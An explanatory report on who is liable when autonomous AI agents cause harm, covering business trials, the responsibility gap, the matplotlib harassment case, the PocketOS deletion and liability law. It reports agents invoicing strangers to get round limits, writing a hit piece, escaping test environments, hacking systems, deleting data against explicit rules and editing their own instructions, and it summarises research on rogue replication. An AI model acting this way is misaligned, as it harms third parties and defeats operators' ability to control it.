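The trial lasted only 77 hours, which put the agents at a disadvantage because few people would make a profit that soon after starting a company. It also had no comparison group of human founders with the same money, time and rules. A longer trial would let agents drop failing products and earn repeat business, but it would also leave more time for refunds, complaints and mistakes. The trial took place in the weeks before Christmas, an unusual period that may have helped a Santa-themed business and made adverts more expensive.

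Fifteen businesses and 12 sales are too few to establish a trend. Bottleneck Labs' agents had no paying customers in August and Fable made 11 sales in the trial that ended in December, but Fable also had better access to adverts, more money and clearer rules. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the answer. *Andon Labs*, a profile published by its investor Y Combinator, describes its business as building autonomous organisations without humans in the loop. Still, Andon Labs published losses for all 15 businesses, which is more than a company would do if it only wanted to advertise. A trial in which agents paid for their own inference would test the claim more directly and show whether an agent could keep running without an operator's money.

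### Businesses that have taken money

Project Vend after its changes is the best-documented case of an agent trading at a positive margin, but it relied on people to provide the premises, stock the shelves and redesign the scaffold when Claudius made mistakes. Its customers also worked in the same building. A positive margin on the goods doesn't show that the shop could have paid for the human help and for inference.

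In MMM-Bench, Fable chose the products, built the sites and won the customers. Andon Labs supplied the capital and accounts and wrote the rules, and agents could pass some tasks to a person. The agent on the dealwork job board kept $2.39 after disputes, before subtracting the cost of running its model. In all three cases agents got people to pay, but none of the cases shows a profit after all costs.

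Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* follows a smaller project, in which an agent called Tally has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. Its owner opened the accounts that legally require a person, gave it a prepaid card and left almost everything else to it. Tally sells a $39 guide to running a business like its own. At the end of its second day, it had 24 visitors and no sales. It had also found another agent selling similar guides, whose site still showed no revenue after about 200 days. Tally would have to sell 257 guides to reach its target, which would take about 250 visitors a day at Fable's conversion rate.

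## The case that agents weaken the link to an accountable operator

Every business trial described so far had a known operator who could stop the agents. When strangers complained about emails from Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5, Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and cancelled their invoices. People who worry about accountability expect victims to get this kind of help less often. An operator has less reason to watch an agent that works dependably for weeks, and an agent that covers its own bills doesn't need an operator's money. As both abilities grow, more agents could do harm with nobody able to explain it, stop it or pay for it.

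Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, considers the customer, who needs to know whom to pursue if an agent sells faulty goods or disappears with a deposit. The law can hold a human sales agent responsible. The law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) explains that an AI agent can't absorb or share liability in this way, so the customer has to find a person or company behind it.

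### Acts that nobody chose

A shop owner can choose every action an agent takes by approving each command before it runs, but an owner who tells the agent to raise sales over the next month chooses only the goal, the budget and the accounts it may use.

Agents take so many actions that close supervision is impractical. In Bottleneck Labs' August trial, seven agents made 27,053 tool calls in 72 hours. One person spending ten seconds on each call would have needed 75 hours, longer than the trial itself. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report warns that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

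An operator who did not choose an agent's act may also say that nobody could have foreseen it. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that companies could use this defence against a negligence claim. The strength of the defence depends on how precisely the operator needed to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone would have predicted that Qwen would use Stripe's invoices to get round a limit on email. But Bottleneck Labs had already seen what it called "fairly destructive behavior" in its July trial, and it was easy to guess that an agent told only to make as much money as possible might bother strangers. The defence is more convincing when a well-tested agent with a narrow job does something bizarre.

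### Responsibility spread across many parties

When an agent built from several suppliers' parts does harm, each party can blame another. The developer can say that it trained a general-purpose model and did not know how this customer would use it. The scaffold maker can say that the operator granted the access. The operator can say that the model made the decision, and the host can say that it only rented out a computer. All of these statements may be true. Each party may also hold only part of the record, which makes it hard to find out whose decision mattered most.

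The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* uses two incidents to show how hard it can be to reconstruct what an agent did. Both involved OpenClaw, a free scaffold that people can run on their own computers. In one, an agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In the other, an agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation.

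Having several parties involved can also help a victim. In July 2024, a California court allowed a discrimination case to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The court held that both the employer and Workday could be directly liable. But Workday is a large company that is easy to find. Victims are worse off if the operator is anonymous and the other parties can plausibly say they knew nothing.

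Agents add more links between the operator and the final action when they delegate. The operator might forbid a lead agent from contacting strangers, and the lead agent might leave that rule out of its instructions to a sub-agent. No person would have decided to drop the rule, and the sub-agent's record would not show that the rule had existed.

Agents can also get people to act for them. Qwen persuaded a software developer to recommend its code-checking service publicly in exchange for a free report, and Andon Labs' agent Luna hired shop staff. Both agents had a known operator. Someone who takes a job from an agent with a hidden operator might never learn whose plan they were helping. If the job harmed someone, that worker might be the only person the victim could find, despite knowing little about the plan.

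### When no company can switch the agent off

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer revoke their access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that people can cheaply remove the refusals a developer trained into such a model. They can also disable separate safeguards such as monitoring models, and the developer cannot patch flaws in copies it does not host.

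Other companies may still be able to stop the agent. If it runs on a rented computer, the host can close the account. Websites and payment companies can refuse to serve it, as two email providers did with Qwen. If the agent runs on the operator's own machine, outsiders can restrict what it reaches, but only the operator can easily turn it off.

That is little help if nobody can reach the operator, who may have used accounts that don't show a real name. An operator may also lose interest, fall ill or die while the agent keeps running. Or the operator may live in a country where the victim can't realistically sue.

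People have defrauded and insulted each other anonymously online for decades, but a person usually had to keep doing the work. An agent can continue after its operator has stopped paying attention, and one operator can run many agents.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, put the argument in philosophical terms in 2004. *The responsibility gap* begins with the premise that a person can fairly be held responsible for an act only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.

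Matthias argues that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out how the machine will behave. Common knowledge may serve as the manual. Everyone knows how to use a candle, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

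A machine that learns while in use breaks this arrangement, because it changes the rules by which it acts. Matthias imagines a lift that studies the traffic in an office tower and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The building's staff gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had altered its own program since installation. Matthias concludes that there is a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly held responsible for them.

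Better engineering would not close the gap completely, because some of these machines learn by trial and error and have to make mistakes to improve. Matthias does not think human checking is a general answer either. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. Operators of unattended agents face a milder version of this problem, since checking reduces the labour they save.

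The argument needs some adjustment because most of today's agents run on models whose parameters stay fixed while they work. But the text the model receives changes as the agent adds to its history, writes notes and edits its own files. An agent that can rewrite its standing instructions is close to the machine Matthias described.

His argument applies to particular acts and is weaker when applied to the decision to use the machine. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without warning people about its dangers. The same reasoning could apply to someone who gives a poorly tested agent access to the internet. The gap is also more about fair blame than compensation. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can still spread the cost through taxes and insurance.

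Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided the responsibility gap into four, separating the inability to blame anyone from the inability to get an explanation. This distinction helps with cases in which a person admits to running an agent but says they don't know why it acted as it did.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In one such case, in February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change that might speed up matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In a blog post on 12 February, Willison (2026) thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated and found signs on the account's profile that it ran on OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal.

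The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, it had searched his past contributions, built a story around his supposed hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. The agent was still active on GitHub later, and nobody had claimed it.

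In mid-February the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously with an explanation, which Shambaugh (2026) published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

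The operator supervised the agent minimally. The operator had told it to find projects, propose changes, answer comments and write a blog about its work, and to schedule most of this itself. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why.

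The operator also shared the agent's "soul document", a plain-text file that set its personality and that the agent could edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained nothing like the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them.

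If it did, the case comes close to Matthias's learning lift. But the operator chose to give the agent a public account, a blog and permission to edit its own instructions, then told it to handle disputes alone. The operator could easily have foreseen that this might harm someone.

All of this depends on an anonymous person's account. Read literally, one sentence of the statement even means that the operator told the agent what to say, though a "not" is probably missing. Shambaugh therefore considered several possibilities and gave his own odds.

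| What may have happened | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | 75% | A continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, with long posts too close together for a person to have written by hand |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | No full activity log, and the operator could have sent messages throughout |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before |

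By these odds, there is a one-in-four chance that a person directed or wrote the attack. Shambaugh argues that how autonomously the agent acted matters little to victims, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. A person who wanted to attack a stranger could use an agent for the research and writing, then blame the agent.

The most worrying part is that the operator came forward by choice and could have stayed silent. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon went quiet. He depended on the operator's cooperation both for an explanation, which he could not verify, and for an end to the agent's activity, and he had nobody to sue without a name.

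The operator may still have been traceable. GitHub and the model providers may have held account or payment details that a court might have been able to obtain. But going to court over a single blog post could be slow and expensive for someone in Shambaugh's position.

### An agent that pays for its own running

Payment details help only if the operator is still paying. In the limiting case, an agent earns enough to keep itself running, and no person has to renew anything. Over any period, it needs

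income > business spending + inference + hosting + replacement

Business spending includes adverts and stock. Hosting is the cost of the computer the agent runs on, which also covers inference if the agent runs an open-weight model on that computer. Replacement is the cost of restoring whatever the agent loses, such as a blocked email account or a closed server.

None of the agents in the recent business trials met this condition. In Andon Labs' 77-hour trial, Claude Fable 5.2 would have failed even if inference had been free. At its estimated average loss of $555 per business, $1,000 would last about six days.

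Each agent in Bottleneck Labs' August trial cost the company about $150 a day with inference included, or $55,000 a year.

Replacement costs are easy to overlook because an operator usually bears them. Qwen lost access to two email providers within three days. An agent that earns money by annoying or cheating people will probably lose accounts more often, so dishonest income may help it survive less than it first appears.

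The leading agents in the vending-machine simulation could probably support themselves if real customers appeared as reliably as simulated ones do.

An agent doesn't have to make a profit to keep running after its operator forgets about it, so this seems possible well before agents become profitable. If someone left an agent $10,000, the money would last about two months at the August rate of spending. It would last much longer if the agent did less, because an idle agent uses almost no inference.

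Even a profitable agent might have an identifiable owner. In the trials, people or companies opened the bank accounts and could empty them. Independent income weakens accountability most when only the agent controls the account, which is much harder to arrange than making a few sales.

### Assessments of agents that persist without an operator

In 2024, METR analysed whether agents could maintain themselves without anyone's permission by obtaining money and computers, copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. It called this rogue replication and found no decisive barrier to it happening on a large scale. The analysis was about what future agents might do, and did not show that agents of the time could do it.

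AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tests some of the necessary skills separately. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still considered real-world success unlikely, because its tasks were simplified and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row undetected. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four 13% of the time. The models also did worse at later stages than at earlier ones.

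*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Euronews, May 2026) reported a controlled experiment in which a model copied itself to another machine, using deliberately vulnerable systems.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the chance that agents inside AI companies will start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard for the companies to find and stop.

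METR acknowledges limits to its independence. Any company could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The conclusion may also be out of date, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

A rogue deployment inside a company would also differ from an agent alone on the internet because the company would own the computers. Victims would therefore have someone to pursue, even if no employee knew about the agents.

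### Hidden operators, lost control and no operator at all

People often use the term "rogue agent" for three cases that pose different problems. The operator may have full control over the agent but be untraceable, a known operator may have lost control of it, or the agent may have no operator.

The matplotlib agent had a hidden operator, who could have stopped it at any time. It is uncertain whether the operator was untraceable, because nobody has shown that a court could not have found them.

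Known companies have lost control of agents several times. According to TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent had escaped a supposedly sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The agent then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

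Another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal on 18 June while researching public spending on medicines. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The damage appears to have been small. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files, but that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and the government had no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

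In these cases the same company developed and operated the agent, which should make accountability as simple as possible. Even so, TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that OpenAI took about three months to disclose the breach. A victim may depend on the operator to admit that an agent was involved. Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) argues that it is unclear who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without human instructions, though TechRadar replies that autonomy gives nobody immunity.

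There is no publicly confirmed case of an agent keeping itself running on the open internet without an operator. The evidence that this could happen comes from controlled tests and from METR's judgment of what agents could plausibly do.

Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because an agent without an operator looks the same to its victims as one whose operator is hiding. MJ Rathbun could have passed for either until its operator wrote to Shambaugh. An operator who wants to avoid paying for damage therefore has a reason to let people believe the agent belongs to nobody.

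## The case that a responsible person can still be named

Some regulators and industry critics think there is nearly always a person or company to sue when an agent causes harm, because people made the choices that allowed it. Someone picked the model, wrote the instructions, connected the tools and supplied the passwords. On this view, letting the agent choose its own steps was also a human decision and doesn't excuse anyone.

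### Ferguson's objection to "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls Ferguson's remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 the Trump administration's clearest statement yet on liability for autonomous agents. Ferguson said that companies use human-sounding language about agents to shield themselves from liability. He argued that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do.

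At the same event, Ferguson said that when AI companies have said a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He wants to rely on the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers. That would matter in a case like OpenAI's breach of the Australian government portal, which the company took about three months to disclose.

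The FTC has begun to act on this view. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The FTC also plans to demand information from METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI have used to investigate incidents. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents to run security tests that lead to real hacks.

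Those tests are the easiest cases for Ferguson, because the developer told the agent to attack something. Qwen 3.8's operator told it only to make money, and nobody told it to invoice strangers. To hold someone responsible for those invoices, a court would have to look at how the operator set up and supervised the agent.

Ferguson has also taken a narrower view of liability than his slogan about tools suggests. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. By Ferguson's standard, an operator who gives an agent a risky job is easier to hold liable than the developer of a general-purpose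 model. Brinsa points out that no statute or court ruling yet supports Ferguson's remarks.

### Gebru and Bender on shifting the blame

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, are critics of the industry who reach a similar conclusion. Their article, *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, appeared in English in MIT Technology Review in September 2026. Bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), introduces their argument that words such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models" transfer agency from the companies to their products. The companies benefit because the product sounds superhuman to customers and the people who built it don't have to account for what they did.

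Gebru and Bender apply this to the break-in at Hugging Face, which they attribute to poor security. Calling the incident a security failure, instead of focusing on a "rogue" model's supposed will, raises questions that people at OpenAI can answer, such as who built the test environment and who was watching it. Gebru also accused AI companies of lobbying to regulate themselves so that they can avoid liability under existing laws, in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

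Gebru and Bender doubt that the models are as capable as the companies claim, but their point about responsibility doesn't depend on that. If a model can break into other companies' systems, its developer has more reason to contain it.

Public warnings about rogue models may even hurt a developer in court, because the developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent escaping control. Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus that agents raise significant and unpredictable legal risks, according to the Milwaukee Sun.

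### Contracts that agents make

US law settled part of this question before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. The drafters described the program in their commentary as a tool of whoever uses it. They also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

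A claimant has to prove that there was an agreement, that the agent's message is attributable to the defendant, and that the defendant broke the agreement and caused a loss. Login records or a payment account can link the message to the defendant. The claimant doesn't have to explain why the agent failed. If a customer of Claude Fable 5.2 had paid for funeral programmes that never arrived, they could have demanded a refund from the business without knowing anything about the model.

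The same rules protect people who never agreed to anything. The software developers who received Qwen's invoices had ordered nothing, so they owed nothing.

Contracts made by mistake are a harder case. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. One side wanted to cancel the trades as an obvious mistake. The court asked what the programmer knew when writing the software, found that the programmer had not known of any such mistake, and let the trades stand. That approach suited a program that always followed fixed rules. A language model's developer has no particular trade in mind, and the operator may have written only a sentence or two of instructions. A court would therefore probably have to ask what the operator knew when starting the agent or while it ran.

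### Negligence

A stranger harmed by an AI agent can't rely on contract law but can sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and caused a foreseeable kind of damage.

The best-known case involving an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission because it treated part of the company's own website as a separate legal entity.

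Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements. He had to show that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on it. He had a screenshot of the conversation, and the defendant was an airline he could easily find. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions, whereas an agent also takes actions. Still, the tribunal's reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that a company uses to deal with customers.

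California has written part of that reasoning into law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law removes one excuse, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. The defendant may therefore revive the excuse by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That claim would probably fail for Qwen's invoices, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

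### Product liability

A claimant who sues the maker of a defective product usually doesn't have to prove carelessness. In most US states, a claimant who says the design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. For an agent, the alternative might be a confirmation step before it deletes anything. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death.

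The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on the supplier's own computers. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Under the new directive, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules help people who cannot inspect a model themselves.

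The directive also deals with machines that learn, on which Matthias based his responsibility gap. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it has to consider how the product may change by learning after sale. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability merely because a lift altered its own program. But the executive stuck in Matthias's lift lost a business opportunity, and the directive doesn't cover financial loss on its own. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Companies can't claim. The directive therefore doesn't cover much of what office agents damage, such as business records and company accounts.

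### Consumer protection and hacking laws

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" conduct. To prove unfairness, it has to show that consumers suffered substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided it, and that no wider benefit outweighs it. To prove deception, it has to show that a company made a misleading claim or omission that would matter to a reasonable customer.

Under a policy statement the FTC has proposed, a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how often its AI system produces inaccurate outputs, though a wrong answer alone isn't necessarily deception, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). By the same reasoning, a company that sells an agent as safe to leave alone could be deceiving consumers if its own tests show frequent failures. In 2024, Ferguson supported a case of this kind against DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its AI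 could do.

Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, although many state laws let consumers bring similar claims. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also limited the FTC's power to recover money for victims. An FTC case may therefore stop a practice without compensating everyone it harmed.

Hacking laws leave a larger gap because they usually require intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly suited to agents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, went further, warning that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human but for which nobody would be liable under current law (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame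 unclear*).

The gap is narrower when a company knows what its agent is doing. In March 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had asked the agent to log in, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The judge treated the agent's access as the company's own conduct, though the order is weak precedent because an appeals court put it on hold. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent breaks into a system without anyone's knowledge. The victim may then have to rely on negligence, which doesn't require intent.

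### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in late April 2026 shows how these routes work when everyone involved is known. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran Claude Opus 4.6. According to Brinsa, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a password problem. It looked for a workaround and found a token, a code that grants access to a service, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, which erased the live database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the host's platform did not require confirmation.

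PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent later wrote a confession listing the ones it had broken. The case is difficult for Ferguson because the agent did not follow its instructions. But Brinsa points out that it never exceeded the access people had given it. Each of the four companies controlled something that could have prevented the loss.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could argue |
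|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (operator) | The agent's rules, the files it could read, and whether to keep a separate backup | The agent broke a clear instruction |
| Cursor (scaffold maker) | Which commands the agent could run without asking | The customer left a powerful token within reach |
| Anthropic (developer) | How the model was trained to treat obstacles and prohibitions | It neither issued the token nor chose what it could do |
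| Cloud host | What the token allowed, and whether deletion needed a second step | The request carried a valid token |

The rental businesses would have the simplest claim, against PocketOS for breach of contract. If PocketOS had promised to keep their bookings available, the businesses would have to prove only that it broke that promise and that they lost money. They wouldn't have to prove which of the four companies made the worst mistake. The contract might cap what PocketOS owed, though.

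PocketOS would find it harder to pass the loss on. The request used PocketOS's own token, so the host could treat the deletion as PocketOS's act. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo some mistakes if the other side's program gave no chance to correct them. That rule wouldn't help here, because a company's own software made the mistake.

A negligence claim against the host or Cursor would look stronger. Asking for confirmation before destroying a customer's live data is easy, and a court might well find that a reasonable company would do it. However, many US courts don't allow negligence or product claims for purely financial losses, because they think businesses should settle such risks in their contracts. PocketOS would have to persuade a court that its lost data counted as damaged property, and the defendants would reply that PocketOS had left the token in the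 file. AB 316 would stop the defendants from blaming the agent's autonomy, but they could still blame each other. The EU directive wouldn't help either, since PocketOS is a company and the data were for professional use.

A consumer protection case would need different evidence, such as an advertisement that promised a safeguard the product didn't have.

The incident therefore supports the claim that people made the decisions that mattered, but it gives less support to the idea that the right party would pay as a result. PocketOS, the smallest party with an obvious mistake of its own, would most likely bear the bulk of the loss.

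### A name is not always enough

Shared fault can also leave innocent customers without full compensation. Suppose a rental business lost $100,000, and a court assigned 60% of the fault to PocketOS, 30% to the host and 10% to Cursor. If PocketOS had gone bankrupt and each defendant owed only its own share, the rental business would get $40,000. Under joint liability, which California applies to economic losses, it could collect the full amount from the host. That is better for the rental business but harsh on the host, which was only 30% at fault.

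Proof costs money too. Moffatt could make his case with a screenshot, but PocketOS would need to get logs from several companies and hire experts to interpret them. Many losses are too small to justify that expense.

None of these laws identifies an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's. California's ban on the autonomy defence helps only once there is a defendant in court. The EU directive is more useful against foreign sellers, because an injured person can seek compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe, and sometimes from a distributor or online marketplace that fails to name its supplier. But it exempts free software released outside commercial activity, so a volunteer's scaffold may have no liable manufacturer.

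A known operator may also be unable to pay for the damage its agent causes. Suppose a company with $50,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected cost is only $500. Even if the company can be named, most of the victim's loss would go uncompensated, and the company has too little reason to be careful.

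### Strict liability

Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. Of the two proposals in Congress that Stanciuc describes, only a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would do this, by holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a claimant would still have to argue about what was reasonable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. Taken literally, his statement is closer to Trahan's draft than to Ferguson's position on Rytr, although the administration prefers existing law to new rules.

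One argument for strict liability is that it discourages people from running agents that cause more harm than they earn. Suppose an agent earns its operator $200 a month but, even with every reasonable precaution, causes strangers an average of $300 a month in harm. Under a negligence rule, the careful operator owes nothing and keeps the agent running. Under strict liability, the operator loses $100 a month and has a reason to stop. This works only if victims can find the operator. If one in four can, the average payment falls to $75 a month and the agent is profitable again.

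Opponents object that developers would pay for choices they can't see. Anthropic didn't put the token in PocketOS's file, and making it pay for the whole loss would give its customers less reason to protect their passwords. Courts could lessen that problem by reducing awards to careless claimants. Developers could also raise prices or require safer settings in their contracts, but those who release open-weight models have no continuing contract with most users and no revenue from them. Strict liability might persuade some of them to stop releasing models, which people who worry about untraceable agents would welcome, though it would dismay researchers who depend on open models.

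Placing strict liability on the operator avoids part of this objection, because the operator chooses the agent's job and what it can access. But operators are more likely than large developers to be poor or hard to find.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is the usual remedy when defendants can't pay. If the company with $50,000 in assets had to buy insurance for the full $1 million, a well-informed insurer would charge at least $10,000 a year, and the company would face the true cost of its agent. The insurer could also offer a discount for separate backups or confirmation steps. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission proposed a more modest, fault-based directive in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025.

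Insurers would first have to work out the price. They have a much shorter record of agents than of car accidents, and the models change every few months. A flaw in one popular model could also cause losses for every operator that uses it at the same time, whereas ten thousand drivers rarely crash for the same reason on the same day. Some insurers are already limiting their exposure. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. If the law required cover that nobody would sell at a price small operators could afford, it would effectively ban them from running agents.

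Dishonest operators would not buy insurance. Compulsory car insurance has the same problem, and some countries have set up funds for the victims. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on insurers, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. The EU directive allows governments to use or create similar schemes when nobody liable can pay. A fund for agents would need someone to finance it, perhaps the developers and hosts, and their careful customers would end up paying for harm caused by anonymous ones. The fund could compensate a victim even if nobody found the operator, but the victim would get no explanation, and the agent might still be running.

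## Can an agent's actions be traced and its payments authorised?

Someone harmed by an agent usually has to find whoever runs it to get an explanation or have it stopped. Tracing is most developed for payments, because banks have to identify their customers and sellers want proof that a buyer agreed to pay. Companies have published several protocols (shared technical rules) for purchases by agents, and these differ widely in what they prove about the person behind the agent.

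### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to reorder mailing boxes overnight and spend no more than $150. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides such a purchase into intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. Different companies may handle these stages, so they have to pass each other evidence of what the owner wanted.

When someone opens a US bank account, the bank has to collect their name, address, date of birth and an identification number, and verify their identity. For a company account, it usually has to identify the main owners as well. An agent has no legal identity to verify, which is one reason people opened the accounts in the business trials. The bank therefore knows the owner's name before the agent uses the account, even if the seller never learns it.

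Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the owner approves mandates, which are signed digital records of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the agent draft the limits, such as the price and the type of goods. The owner then reads and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary fixed code instead of a language model. The approved mandates include the agent's public key, which lets other companies check that later signatures came from the same agent.

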